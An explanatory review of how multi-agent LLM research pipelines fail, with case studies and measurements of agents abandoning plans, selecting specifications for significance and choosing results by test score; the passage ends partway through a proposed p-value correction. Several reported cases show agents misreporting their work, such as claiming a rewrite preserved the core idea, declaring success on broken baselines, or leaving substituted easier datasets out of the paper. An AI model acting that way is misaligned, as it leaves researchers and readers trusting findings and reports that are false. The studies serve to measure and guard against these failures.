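# Multi-agent LLM research pipelines: how they fail when unconstrained, and what deterministic execution and human decision gates change

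## What multi-agent research pipelines are and what it means to leave them unconstrained

A multi-agent research pipeline is a program that turns a dataset or a topic into a finished paper by passing the work from one language-model agent to the next. One agent proposes a question, another analyses the data, another writes the text, and another criticises the draft. The first ones appeared in 2024. Most of the early pipelines did machine-learning research, where every experiment runs on a computer, and developers have since built them for economics, biology, physics and mathematics.

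The reliability of the resulting papers depends heavily on the pipeline's design. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) used one language model throughout and found critical failures in 72% of social-science runs that went from start to finish without constraints. The rate was 16% when fixed code did the computing and a person had to approve three decisions. A critical failure is a defect serious enough that nobody should rely on the output.

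### Agents, roles and the shared record

A large language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it tools, such as a file system, a search engine or a code runner, and calls it in a loop. The model writes an instruction, the program executes it and adds the output to the model's input, and the model writes the next instruction. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, define agents in much the same way and add that they can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, count a system as an autonomous research agent if it picks the next step in at least one stage of the research, which excludes a chat in which a human directs every step.

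An agent's role is mostly a prompt and a set of permitted tools. *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline in which a "PhD" agent and a "Postdoc" agent agree on a research plan in dialogue, and an "ML Engineer" agent then writes the experiment code. Often the same model is used for every role and only the instructions change, although the job titles suggest people with different training.

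The orchestrator is the program that decides which agent runs next. It also keeps the shared record of the run, which later agents read and add to. The record is needed because a paper depends on hundreds of small facts that have to carry over from one stage to the next, such as which variable measures income, which people the analysis left out, and which result failed. *Agent Systems for Academic Research Automation* (Beneventano, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) found that one system after another had adopted some explicit record like this. Without one, a pipeline can only maintain continuity by prompting the model repeatedly, and the sections of the paper become inconsistent as earlier constraints are lost.

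### One run, from dataset to draft

HLER (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research) is a pipeline for empirical economics with a full published example. Its current design has eight roles: data audit, data profiling, question generation, data construction, identification assessment, estimation, drafting and review. The example comes from the first version, which Zhu and Wang built with seven agents (*HLER*, 2026). In that version, the estimation agent handled identification as part of its analysis plan. The orchestrator stored everything in an object called RunState.

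The researcher specified labour economics as the field and restricted the study to rural women in China. The data audit agent then read the file headers and schemas of the available data and returned an inventory. It selected the China Health and Nutrition Survey, which has repeatedly interviewed the same households since 1989, and listed 285 variables covering the years up to 2011.

The profiling agent took the inventory and the data as input and produced a statistical summary of distributions, correlations and gaps. It counted 57,203 observations, 23% of which had no value for income variables. It also warned that education and occupation might be hard to disentangle, which came up again later in the run.

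The question agent used the audit and the profile to write eight candidate questions, seven of which passed the feasibility checks. The researcher picked the top-ranked one, on whether more education reduces the occupational gender gap among rural women. The wording is odd because a gap between women and men cannot show up in a sample of women alone. The main regression, as Zhu and Wang describe it, relates education to occupational category, and they mention no comparison with men. A question can pass a check that its variables exist and still not closely match the analysis that follows.

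Data construction turns raw files and a chosen question into the table used for the statistical analysis. Here the table identified each person and each survey wave. The sample restrictions, each of which could have been chosen differently, left 19,466 observations, about a third of the original number.

The next step is identification, the argument and design that allow an estimate from observational data to count as a causal effect. The main threat is confounding, where a third factor drives both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. For example, women with more schooling may come from richer families, and family money may also help them get better jobs. Schooling and occupation would then be correlated even if schooling had no effect on occupation. Causation may also run in reverse, as when a job leads someone to get more training.

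HLER's answer was a fixed-effects regression, which in its simplest form is

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + βxᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

where y is the occupation of person i in wave t, x is her education, ε is everything left over, and β is the effect of interest. The term αᵢ is a separate constant for each person. It absorbs whatever stays the same about her, including the family she grew up in, so that β rests only on changes within one person's life. Family background therefore stops being a confounder. A move to a city that brings both new schooling and a new job does not. There is a further cost, since most adults finish their education before they start work, and the estimate has to lean on the few whose schooling changed between waves.

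Another common design, difference-in-differences, will come up repeatedly. Suppose a health-insurance scheme reaches some counties and not others, and clinic visits rise by 10 per 100 people where it arrived and by 4 elsewhere. Researchers using this design attribute the difference, 6 visits per 100 people, to the scheme. That is right only if visits would have risen equally in both groups without the scheme, an assumption economists call parallel trends. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so researchers compare the two groups' trends in the years before the scheme began. If those trends already differed, the assumption is doubtful.

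Estimation uses the table and the design to produce coefficients and measures of their uncertainty. It also produces a p-value, the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero and the model's assumptions held. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant. The false-positive rate is the share of tests that find an effect when none exists, and under that convention it should be 5%. It stays at 5% only if the analyst fixes the specification, the full set of choices about sample, variables, model and test, before seeing the results. A small p-value also doesn't rule out confounding. If family wealth produces the whole association between schooling and jobs, a large enough survey will still produce a tiny p-value for that association.

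The drafting agent turned the tables and figures into a manuscript of 5,563 words. The review agent scored it from 1 to 10 on several criteria and objected to its weak point, reverse causality and a thin case for identification. It asked for sensitivity analyses and for event-study specifications, which estimate an effect separately for each period before and after some change. Three rounds of re-analysis and rewriting lengthened the paper to 7,282 words and raised its overall score from 4.6 to 6.5 and its identification score from 3.2 to 5.8. These gains deserve some suspicion because, as Zhu and Wang acknowledge, the same underlying model wrote and graded the paper.

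A complete HLER run typically takes 20 to 25 minutes and costs between $0.80 and $1.50 in model fees. In the first version, a person intervened at two points, to choose the question and to decide whether the paper was fit to publish.

### The two properties of an unconstrained pipeline

A pipeline is unconstrained when agents write and run the analysis code themselves and no person has to approve a step before the next one starts. A pipeline can have either of these properties without the other.

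In Agent Laboratory, agents write the code. The coding module starts from an empty file and writes a program from the research plan. If the program crashes, the module gets three attempts to repair it. If the program works, a language model scores it between 0 and 1 on how well the code and its output follow the plan. The module keeps the best-scoring programs and edits them further. Two runs on the same data can produce different programs, and so different results. With fixed code, which a person wrote beforehand, the same input always gives the same output.

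A human decision gate halts the pipeline until somebody approves, changes or rejects what comes next. This is stricter than letting a researcher watch, comment or stop the run, as many systems do.

| System | Who writes the analysis code | Must a person approve a step? |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | Agents, from a human template or from scratch | No |
| Agent Laboratory, autonomous mode | Agents | No, once a person has supplied the idea |
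| Agent Laboratory, co-pilot mode | Agents | Yes, after each subtask |
| Carl | Agents | Yes, between stages |
| Autonomous Policy Evaluation | Agents | No |
| HLER, first version | Agents plan, standard statistical libraries estimate | Yes, at two points |
| HLER, current version | Fixed code | Yes, at three points |

### From robot scientists to written papers

The wish to automate research is much older than language models. Gusev and Bernal Neira trace it to programs such as BACON, which rediscovered physical laws from tables of data in the 1980s, and Adam, a "robot scientist" of the 2000s that formed hypotheses about yeast genetics and tested them in an automated laboratory. People had designed Adam's model of the organism, its tests and its range of possible hypotheses in advance. Ding and colleagues point out that Adam also logged its reasoning in machine-readable form, so others could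 audit each claim.

The AI Scientist, first released in 2024, gave up most of that structure. Given a subfield of machine learning, it generates ideas, discards those too close to existing papers, writes and runs experiments, drafts a manuscript and reviews it. The first version modified a working code template supplied by a person. A later version writes its code from scratch and explores many variants in parallel. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored 6.33 on average, above the acceptance threshold for the workshop, which took 70% of submissions. The team then withdrew it as planned. Nobody edited the papers, but people picked the most promising outputs at each stage, partly by checking whether the code correctly implemented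 the idea. Lu and colleagues say that the pipeline would have produced the same papers without this filtering, but alongside others and at greater cost. That is a fair description of the pipeline, but the filtering also means that the workshop's reviewers never saw its typical output.

Carl, a system built by the company Autoscience, writes its own code, but people must check its work before experiments begin, before writing begins, and after the paper is complete, according to Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. AI News (2025) describes the checks during the run as only "continue" or "stop" signals meant to save computing costs. The company's staff did more work afterwards, reviewing every line of code and rerunning the experiments before submission. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three of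 four papers passed double-blind review, with varying amounts of human involvement. Such results have attracted investment, and Buntz (2026), in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*, reports that the company plans to deploy hundreds of automated research scientists.

In the social sciences, the clearest case of an unconstrained system at scale is the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich. Its agents find a question, fetch public data, write the statistical code and draft the paper. *The Ideation Bottleneck* (2026) counts 912 economics papers from the project. Human-written articles from two leading economics journals won 82.9% of head-to-head comparisons with the project's papers. This figure is only a rough guide to quality, because the journal articles set a high standard and a language model judged the comparisons.

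By September 2026, humans could contribute even less. Gusev and Bernal Neira gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a scope, access to literature and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct, useful progress and not to stop. The two researchers supplied no scientific ideas, and the agents produced notes, drafts and formal proofs faster than the pair could review them.

### Why empirical research is a hard case

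Much of what automated research has achieved relies on an outside check that is easy to run. A system can time a new sorting program against the old one to see whether it is faster, and a proof assistant can verify a formal proof step by step. Ding and colleagues argue that discovery is trustworthy when this kind of verifier, rather than the model's own judgement, determines which results count. Beneventano and colleagues conclude that the strength, cost and speed of the available check limit how much autonomy a research system can safely have.

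Machine-learning research can be partly checked by whether a new method scores higher on a test set, although a paper can still misdescribe how the method got that score. Causal claims about people have no equivalent check. In the study of rural women, software can confirm that the variables exist, the code runs, the numbers in the text match the regression output and the cited articles are real, but the conclusion can still be false. The claim is about what work a particular woman would have done with a different education, and no dataset contains that.

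That leaves indirect evidence, such as trends before a policy took effect or estimates that hold up under other reasonable specifications, and an argument about why some people got more schooling than others. Judging that argument takes knowledge of the setting. Zhu and colleagues had three economists or quantitative social scientists read and grade the output of every run.

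## Questions the data cannot answer and plans the agents abandon

A pipeline can go wrong before it computes anything by choosing a question its dataset cannot answer. It can also start with a sound plan and then carry out a different one. Neither problem necessarily stops the run, because an agent that cannot find a variable or finish a computation can often substitute something else and continue.

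### Questions written without seeing the data

A language model given only a dataset's name has to infer what the dataset contains. Its inferences tend to be reasonable, since most household surveys record schooling, income and health, but a particular survey may lack the variable in question. A study design can fail even if the dataset contains every variable it needs. HLER's copy of the China Health and Nutrition Survey, for example, ends in 2011, so it has no data on what happened after China's two-child policy began in 2016.

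HLER deals with questions the data cannot answer by starting the question agent only once it has the audit and the profile. The profile matters because a variable can exist and still be useless, for instance if hardly anyone answered that survey question. A screening step then scores the candidate questions for feasibility, and a researcher who likes none of them can ask for a new batch under different restrictions.

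Zhu and Wang tested the procedure over 14 runs, in which the same model wrote questions with the audit and the profile, and also with only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. The runs covered the Chinese survey, historical population records from Liaoning, and UK Biobank, a large biomedical dataset. Two researchers judged every question independently and resolved disagreements by discussion. A question passed if its variables existed, its design suited the structure of the data, and HLER's statistical methods could address it.

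| | With audit and profile | With name and field only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions generated | 79 | 82 |
| Feasible | 69 (87%) | 34 (41%) |
| Variables missing | 4 | 20 |
| Design incompatible with the data | 6 | 17 |
| Other failures | 0 | 11 |

Zhu and Wang do not itemise the 11 other failures. Presumably those questions needed methods that HLER did not support, and a model that had seen only a name and a field could not have known which methods were available. Some of the questions may have been good. Counting all 11 as feasible would raise the feasibility rate without the audit from 41% to 55%, still well below 87%.

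The test removed the audit and the profile together, so it doesn't show whether a bare list of variables would have produced most of the improvement. Four questions named variables that weren't in the data even though the model had the full inventory, which is a reason to keep the screening step. Zhu and colleagues also counted infeasible questions as critical failures in their later 280-run experiment.

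### Feasible questions that lead nowhere

A feasible question may still be dull, and the data may be unable to separate cause from correlation. Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their procedure does not guarantee meaningful or novel hypotheses. Across the 12 runs that finished, the review agent's average score for novelty rose only from 5.2 to 5.5 out of 10 after revision, while its score for clarity rose from 4.3 to 6.4.

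Looking for questions that suit an available method can also narrow the range of research. According to *The Ideation Bottleneck*, 74% of the Zurich project's economics papers use difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human-written papers. To judge ideas separately from execution, the study reduced each paper to a summary of 120 to 150 words and scored the summary with language models trained on publication outcomes. The human-written papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution. The study attributes about 71% of the quality gap to ideas, but that figure is 2.23 divided by the sum of the two differences, so it doesn't predict how much the project's papers would improve with better ideas.

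More direct evidence comes from people who carried out AI-generated ideas themselves. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, randomly assigned 43 researchers to implement one idea each about language models, 24 of them AI-generated and 19 human, without telling them which kind they had. The researchers spent 103 hours on average. They could adjust experimental details such as the choice of dataset, but could not substantially change the method. Experts then reviewed the results blind.

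Before execution, reviewers gave the AI ideas an overall score of 5.4 out of 10 and the human ideas 4.6. Afterwards, the AI ideas scored 3.4 and the human ideas 4.0. The final difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts once, but the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores. Careless implementation is an unlikely explanation for the larger drop, because reviewers rated both groups as equally faithful to the original proposals.

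Part of the trouble was that six AI ideas called for people to evaluate the model's output, for example by recruiting native speakers of several languages, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. Leaving out the six did not alter the result, and Si and colleagues put more weight on reviewers' tendency to assume before execution that a method would work. Scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, which is a problem for any pipeline that ranks its candidate questions and pursues the top one. The ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and concerned only prompting techniques.

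### Plans with gaps in them

Agents also seem better at finding a problem than at deciding how to study it. *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with the decisions behind human papers. The best idea for each paper fully matched 42% of the checklist items about the problem and 12% of those about the method. These match rates measure resemblance rather than quality, since a different method may be just as good.

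A plan that never specifies the method is worse. *IdeaAMBIG* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) collects 163 real cases in which people implementing machine-learning research found a decision missing or ambiguous, and later evidence showed what it should have been. In one specification, the ambiguous term "activated parameters" left the size of a comparison network unclear. An agent that finds such a gap can ask about it or make an assumption, but the assumption may produce working code for a different method.

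The best of 13 models recovered only 9.6% of the gaps unaided. To get credit, a model also had to assign the gap to the right category. Without that requirement, the same model's accuracy at locating gaps rose from 16.0% to 40.5%. When told what the gap was, the model produced a suitable question or check about 80% of the time. Ma and colleagues also examined the 24 AI-written proposals from Si and colleagues' study and confirmed gaps of this kind in seven.

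### Four attempts, three failures

Agents sometimes depart from a plan even when it is clear. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro handled ideas, hypotheses, planning, evaluation, revision and outlining, and Claude Code wrote and ran the programs. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

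One of the failures concerned world models, which are networks that learn to predict how an environment responds to actions, so that a planner can test actions without taking them. The idea was to train a world model that handles chance events together with a planner that searches a tree of possible actions, which would make the model most accurate where the planner relied on it. Outside experts thought the idea worthwhile but warned about how much computing it would need. The agents never addressed the warning and recommended the project under a limit of six hours on one graphics processor.

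Claude Code wrote a planner that handled one situation at a time and a training loop that fed it many at once. After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its steps, and then it hit the cloud service's time limits. Instead of working around the limits, Claude Code rewrote the training script to use a standard actor-critic method, in which one network picks actions and another estimates their value. The rewrite removed the tree search, which was the point of the study, but Claude Code said the new version preserved the project's core idea and was far more efficient.

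The evaluation agent noticed that the method's name no longer fitted the code. It also found that the experiment could not have tested the hypothesis in any case. The test environment was FrozenLake, a simple game about crossing ice without falling into a hole. Both the new system and the baseline had a catastrophe rate of 0.0, the best possible score, so the experiment could not show an advantage for either. The run also used only one random seed, which left no way to tell how much the results would vary by chance.

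Trehan and Chopra group the problems from all four attempts into six failure modes. They call the loss of the tree search "implementation drift", and they treat the uninformative game and the single seed as a lack of scientific taste. Another failure mode is a bias towards what was common in the training data. In an attempt involving the card game Hanabi, the model kept returning to an unmaintained library. When an unrelated error came up, it attributed the error to the correct library and switched back to the unmaintained one.

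Agents also lost track of earlier decisions, which can happen within one agent's work as well as between agents. The coding agent made up settings instead of looking them up in the plan. Agents can also fail because they don't know enough about the field. In the other world-model attempt, a coding mistake gave the baseline rewards of zero, and the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks, but the agents went ahead with the comparison anyway.

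The last failure mode is declaring success despite such results. Trehan and Chopra trace it partly to evaluation agents that relied on the coding agent's reports instead of the raw logs. They suspect that training models to be agreeable also contributes, but they did not test this in the case study.

Their remedies address most of these problems one by one:

- Keep the names of libraries and datasets out of the early stages, and supply current documentation when coding starts.
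- Prepare several hypotheses, so that one failed experiment does not end the project.
- Write the code, test it and run it as separate tasks.
- Store settings in one file and log the decisions of each session.
- Make evaluators read raw output.

The fixes only partly helped. After an error, the coding agent still went back to old libraries, and the accumulating files also became hard to manage.

A plan can leave routine details, such as a library version, until coding starts, but it must settle the decisions that define the method, such as the choice of a tree search. This distinction mostly reconciles the advice to hold back detail with Ma and colleagues' finding that plans leave out too much. Even a complete plan would not have saved the world-model attempt, because the plan specified the tree search and nothing prevented the coding agent from replacing it.

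Trehan and Chopra tried only four ideas, running each once or twice, which is too few to show how common any of these failures are. They also did not measure how much each remedy contributed, and the models they used date from 2025. The one idea that succeeded did so partly because the team had chosen it for being easy to carry out. It involved data analysis and no complex new model, and people still had to catch degenerate output and tone down the paper's claims.

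### Larger samples and newer agents

The best source for how often agents depart from their plans is *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which three coding agents, each working alone rather than in a team, wrote 117 computer-science papers. Two of the researchers compared every paper with its code and output, and in 23.9% of the papers the work departed from the plan or from what the paper reported. Typical examples were a baseline that never appeared in the code and a planned experiment that never ran.

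| Agent | Experiments planned per trial | Plan and execution differ | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 10.6 | 17.9% | 25.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 5.7 | 20.5% | 41.0% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 13.2 | 33.3% | 82.1% |

Zhang and colleagues blame overambitious planning for how often Kimi Code departed from its plans. Ambition cannot fully explain this, because Claude Code planned nearly twice as many experiments as Codex and departed from its plans slightly less often. More computing power did not help much. When Codex repeated its more demanding projects on faster hardware, the average review score fell from 4.51 to 4.26.

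The substitutions can be as drastic as the one in the world-model attempt. An audit in *ScientistOne* (2026) flagged 95 mismatches between the described method and the code across 25 AI-written papers. In some of them, the code implemented a different kind of algorithm from the one in the text.

By mid-2026, agents had become much better at the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model fees for each. The agents debugged hardware problems and ran hundreds of experiments, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

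These agents abandoned their plans for a different reason. One had set aside about 42 hours to explore three methods, but it stopped after five hours, when it had tried only the first and seen some positive results. To prevent this, the researchers had barred the agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, but they let a subagent waive the rule if it judged the exploration sufficient. Both agents also ignored explicit limits on the paper's length.

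Unlike Trehan and Chopra's agents, they did not declare success. They reported negative results openly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented experiments to reach a better conclusion. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol showed most of the same weaknesses. The evidence is thin because the study covered only two research questions and the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers.

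Writing a plan in a form that software can check is one way to hold an agent to it. *Beyond Execution* (2026) deals with agents that reproduce published experiments and may silently use less data, fewer training steps or even random weights when a run proves difficult. Its system records the required components, datasets, baselines and metrics in a contract before coding begins, then checks the code and results against it. In new research, the plan would have to replace the published paper as the reference, which only works if the plan is complete.

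Another approach is to fix most of the experiment in advance. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) supplied the starting code, the data and the performance measure for two problems in training language models. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 84% of its own ideas to run on one problem and 90% on the other. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, 42% and 78% ran. A run counted if it produced a valid score, whether or not the code matched the idea. A mismatch matters less here than in a causal study, because the score directly measures whether the change helped.

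Searching with these scores as feedback raised accuracy on a mathematics task from 48.0% to 69.4%. Using the scores as a training reward improved the model's average idea but not its best, because the model converged on a few ideas that were easy to implement.

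## Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

A p-value is valid only for a specification fixed in advance. In a specification search, the analyst tries several specifications and decides which to report after seeing their results. This makes the reported p-value too small, even if the code is correct and the paper quotes the number accurately. Trying many variations and keeping the best is still a sensible way to raise a score, such as accuracy on a mathematics task.

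### How a search creates false positives

Suppose there are no effects to find and an agent runs k independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance that every test correctly finds nothing is 0.95ᵏ, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

That is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Specifications tried on one dataset are usually correlated, which lowers these figures. Two regressions that differ only in whether they control for age will mostly agree, so the second adds little chance of a new false positive. Switching the outcome from earnings to psychological distress is closer to running a new test. The formula therefore can't predict how often a particular agent will produce a false positive, so researchers have to measure that rate.

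The search can be unintentional. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent that studies a minimum-wage increase, finds a larger response among teenagers than among adults, and reports a test for teenagers. The agent may have run only one regression, but it would have tested adults if their response had been larger. It therefore tends to report the test for teenagers when the data happen to favour it.

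Even a mild preference for smaller p-values can raise the false positive rate. Suppose an agent chooses between two analyses and picks the first with probability 1 − p, where p is the first analysis's p-value. With no effect, p is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the first analysis half the time. When it does, the probability that p is at most u is 2u − u². At u = 0.05 that is 9.75%, almost twice the intended rate, although the agent never set out to find a significant result.

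Agents can also search for a strong result while describing their work as restrained. Gunsilius and colleagues gave GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, survey data on immigration and attitudes to welfare, and asked for the most compelling finding. After its first regression, the agent logged that trying the other outcomes was only a "breadth check". It ran regressions on all six outcomes and led with the one that had the clearest negative estimate.

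### How often agents report effects that do not exist

To measure the problem, Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from an imaginary randomised trial of an employment programme. Each dataset had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, recorded after 6 and 12 months. The programme had no effect on any outcome. The researchers prompted the agent to report one compelling, defensible finding to motivate a team's next study, explain its choice and discuss how exploratory the finding was.

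| Agent | Share of zero-effect datasets with a significant finding |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

A test chosen in advance would have been significant about 5% of the time. Eighteen independent tests, one for each outcome at each date, would produce at least one false positive in 60% of datasets. Three of the agents exceeded that rate, which was possible because the instructions also let them choose subgroups and control variables. Sol, Sonnet and Opus counted a median of 312 to 378 tests in the reports where they corrected for multiple testing.

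The request for a compelling finding encouraged the search, and a narrower request would have left less room for it. Simulated data might also have caused unusual behaviour, so the researchers repeated the exercise with GPT-6-Luna on data from three published experiments. They shuffled the treatment or invented one so that no effect could exist. The agent still reported a significant result in 97% of 102 datasets.

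Logs from another exercise show how the search proceeds. The agents analyzed data from a classic study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. The agents had to use difference-in-differences, but they could choose how to measure employment and whether to account for differences between restaurant chains. They picked a given option 2 to 12.6 times as often when it produced the most significant result. Nearly all of them (97.9%) ran some analysis before writing a script for it.

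Other AI models reviewed these analyses and judged at least 98.5% of them methodologically sound. Those judgments are plausible, because each choice was reasonable by itself. But a reviewer who sees only the chosen specification cannot tell whether the agent would have chosen it if the result had been dull.

### How far personas and prompts move the results

In a many-analyst study, independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. In one well-known study, 73 human teams examined whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Agents make it practical to repeat such studies thousands of times and let researchers vary the analyst's instructions while holding everything else fixed.

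Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, collected 4,946 runs from four language models. The models tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance slows programmers down, and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. Each prompt used one of five framings, ranging from describing the hypothesis as implausible to openly encouraging the model to search for significance. The share of runs in which the model declared the hypothesis supported differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between those two extremes, depending on the dataset. Describing the hypothesis as plausible instead of implausible made a modest difference.

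An AI auditor with access to the full transcripts rejected a third of the runs, including more than half of those prompted to seek confirmation. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it.

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) found that giving agents a stated belief could shift the estimates they reported. The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, read a short paragraph expressing a view, such as support for or opposition to immigration, and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the hundred to report. On the immigration question, the average estimates of agents given opposing views differed by 0.020, compared with a gap of 0.028 between human researchers with opposing views.

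The difference was close to zero in the first round. It grew as agents used earlier results to decide what to try next, and again when they chose which model to report. An anti-immigration agent treated a negative association between immigration and welfare support as a consistent finding. A pro-immigration agent saw almost the same association, attributed it to differences between countries, and added controls for them. Both responses are defensible. An AI review for major errors passed 86% of the final reports, and a majority of human experts passed 31 of the 40 reports sampled.

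Miao and colleagues may have found a stronger effect of belief than Bertran and colleagues did partly because the ten rounds gave the agents many opportunities to act on their beliefs. The effect also seems to depend on the model. When Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the immigration study with the same prompts, Sonnet 4.6 again produced opposing conclusions. With Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent assigned a view for or against immigration reported a significant result that matched it. But GPT-6-Luna also found an effect in 98% of the zero-effect trials, so it still selects on significance even though it is less responsive to personas.

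A prompt can also change the conclusion with little effect on the estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on the immigration question. Giving the agents an anti-immigration outlook changed their methods but not their overall estimates or verdicts. When explicitly told to look for supporting results, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the distribution of its estimates hardly changed.

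The shift happened when the agent combined many estimates into one verdict. A rule for this step might be that a hypothesis is supported if at least four of six estimates are negative and significant. Under the confirmatory prompt, Claude Code left the rule out instead of relaxing it. Fixing the estimation code in advance would not have prevented this, because the estimates were much the same in both cases, so the rule for interpreting them has to be set in advance too.

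### Whether models refuse to search

Models sometimes decline to p-hack, that is, to search for a significant result. In a 2026 working paper, Samuel Asher and colleagues at Stanford University examined whether Claude Code and Codex p-hack. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, cite that paper as showing that the models' safeguards against p-hacking fail when a user simply reframes the request.

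In the minimum-wage exercise, Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused a request for the most statistically compelling result, writing that picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data would overstate the evidence. It had still looked that many times, but it did not appear to select by result. Across repeated runs, it chose its main analysis about as often when the result was favourable as when it was not. Gunsilius and colleagues noticed that Sonnet often recognised the Card and Krueger data, so they disguised the variables, years and names, and the model still showed no significant sign of selecting by result.

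The same model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials. A model's good behaviour on one task is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave on the next, so a pipeline's developers cannot rely on having seen their model refuse once.

### Selecting machine-learning results by test score

A similar problem occurs in machine learning. Researchers train a model on one part of the data, use a validation set to choose between versions, and keep a test set for a final measurement. If they instead choose the version with the best test score, that score partly reflects luck and will overstate how well the model does on new data.

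Luo and colleagues looked for this and three other pitfalls in Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They invented a task in which a model classifies sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the task could not have been in either system's training data. They then designed a test for each pitfall. To detect training on test data, for instance, they mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a method that hadn't trained on the test data should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively.

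| Pitfall | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | Ignored difficulty, but took the first four on the list in 82% of selections | Favoured easy ones: 47% of choices when it saw earlier best scores, 18% when it did not |
| Training on test data | Not found | Not found |
| Reporting only the flattering metric | Not found, but the order of metrics in the prompt affected the choice | Not found, but it sometimes substituted other metrics |
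| Selecting results by test score | Found | Found |

A few runs scored above the ceiling, some at 100%. In these runs, the systems had used a subset of the data or made up an easier dataset, and the finished papers sometimes didn't mention it. The systems had not trained on the test data, so the researchers correctly recorded that this pitfall had not occurred, but a reader would still be misled.

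To test for selection, Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them by their results. They then reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test score, and asked each system to choose again. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before. The AI Scientist chose the original top experiment 82.0% of the time before the reversal and 31.5% afterward. It never chose the bottom experiment before the reversal, but did so 49.0% of the time afterward. Agent Laboratory chose the top experiment 78.5% of the time before and 43.5% afterward.

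This bias arises because the component that decides which experiments to keep can see the test results. Hiding those results until the choice is final would prevent them from influencing it.

Detecting the pitfalls afterwards is harder. Luo and colleagues had another language model audit 200 projects for each pitfall, half of which contained it. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74%. For selection by test score, where the discarded experiments appear only in the logs, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70%.

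Even with the logs and code, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects, while catching 78% of the flawed ones. If only one project in ten had a flaw, more than three-quarters of its warnings would be false alarms. The researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and naturally occurring ones may be easier or harder to spot. Logs are worth keeping, but this auditor could only suggest which projects a person should examine.

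### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

The traditional remedy for running many tests is to adjust the p-value. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests, and the Holm correction is slightly less strict. Agents often apply these corrections without being asked. In the minimum-wage exercise, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 specifications and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70.

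But the number of tests counted depends on the data. On subsamples of the same restaurants, Sol counted from 6 to 194 tests. A valid correction has to cover every analysis the agent might have reported on other data, including those it never ran on this data. Readers also rarely saw adjusted figures. In the simulated trials, agents never returned the corrected p-value for their main finding. Depending on the agent, 31% to 85% of the reports with significant findings opened without a concrete reason for doubt.

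Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that does not depend on counting. It exploits the fact that an agent, unlike a human researcher, can repeat a study with no memory of the first attempt:

1. Run the agent once on the full data. Save its code and its p-value, u, and have it state exactly which model and hypothesis it tested.
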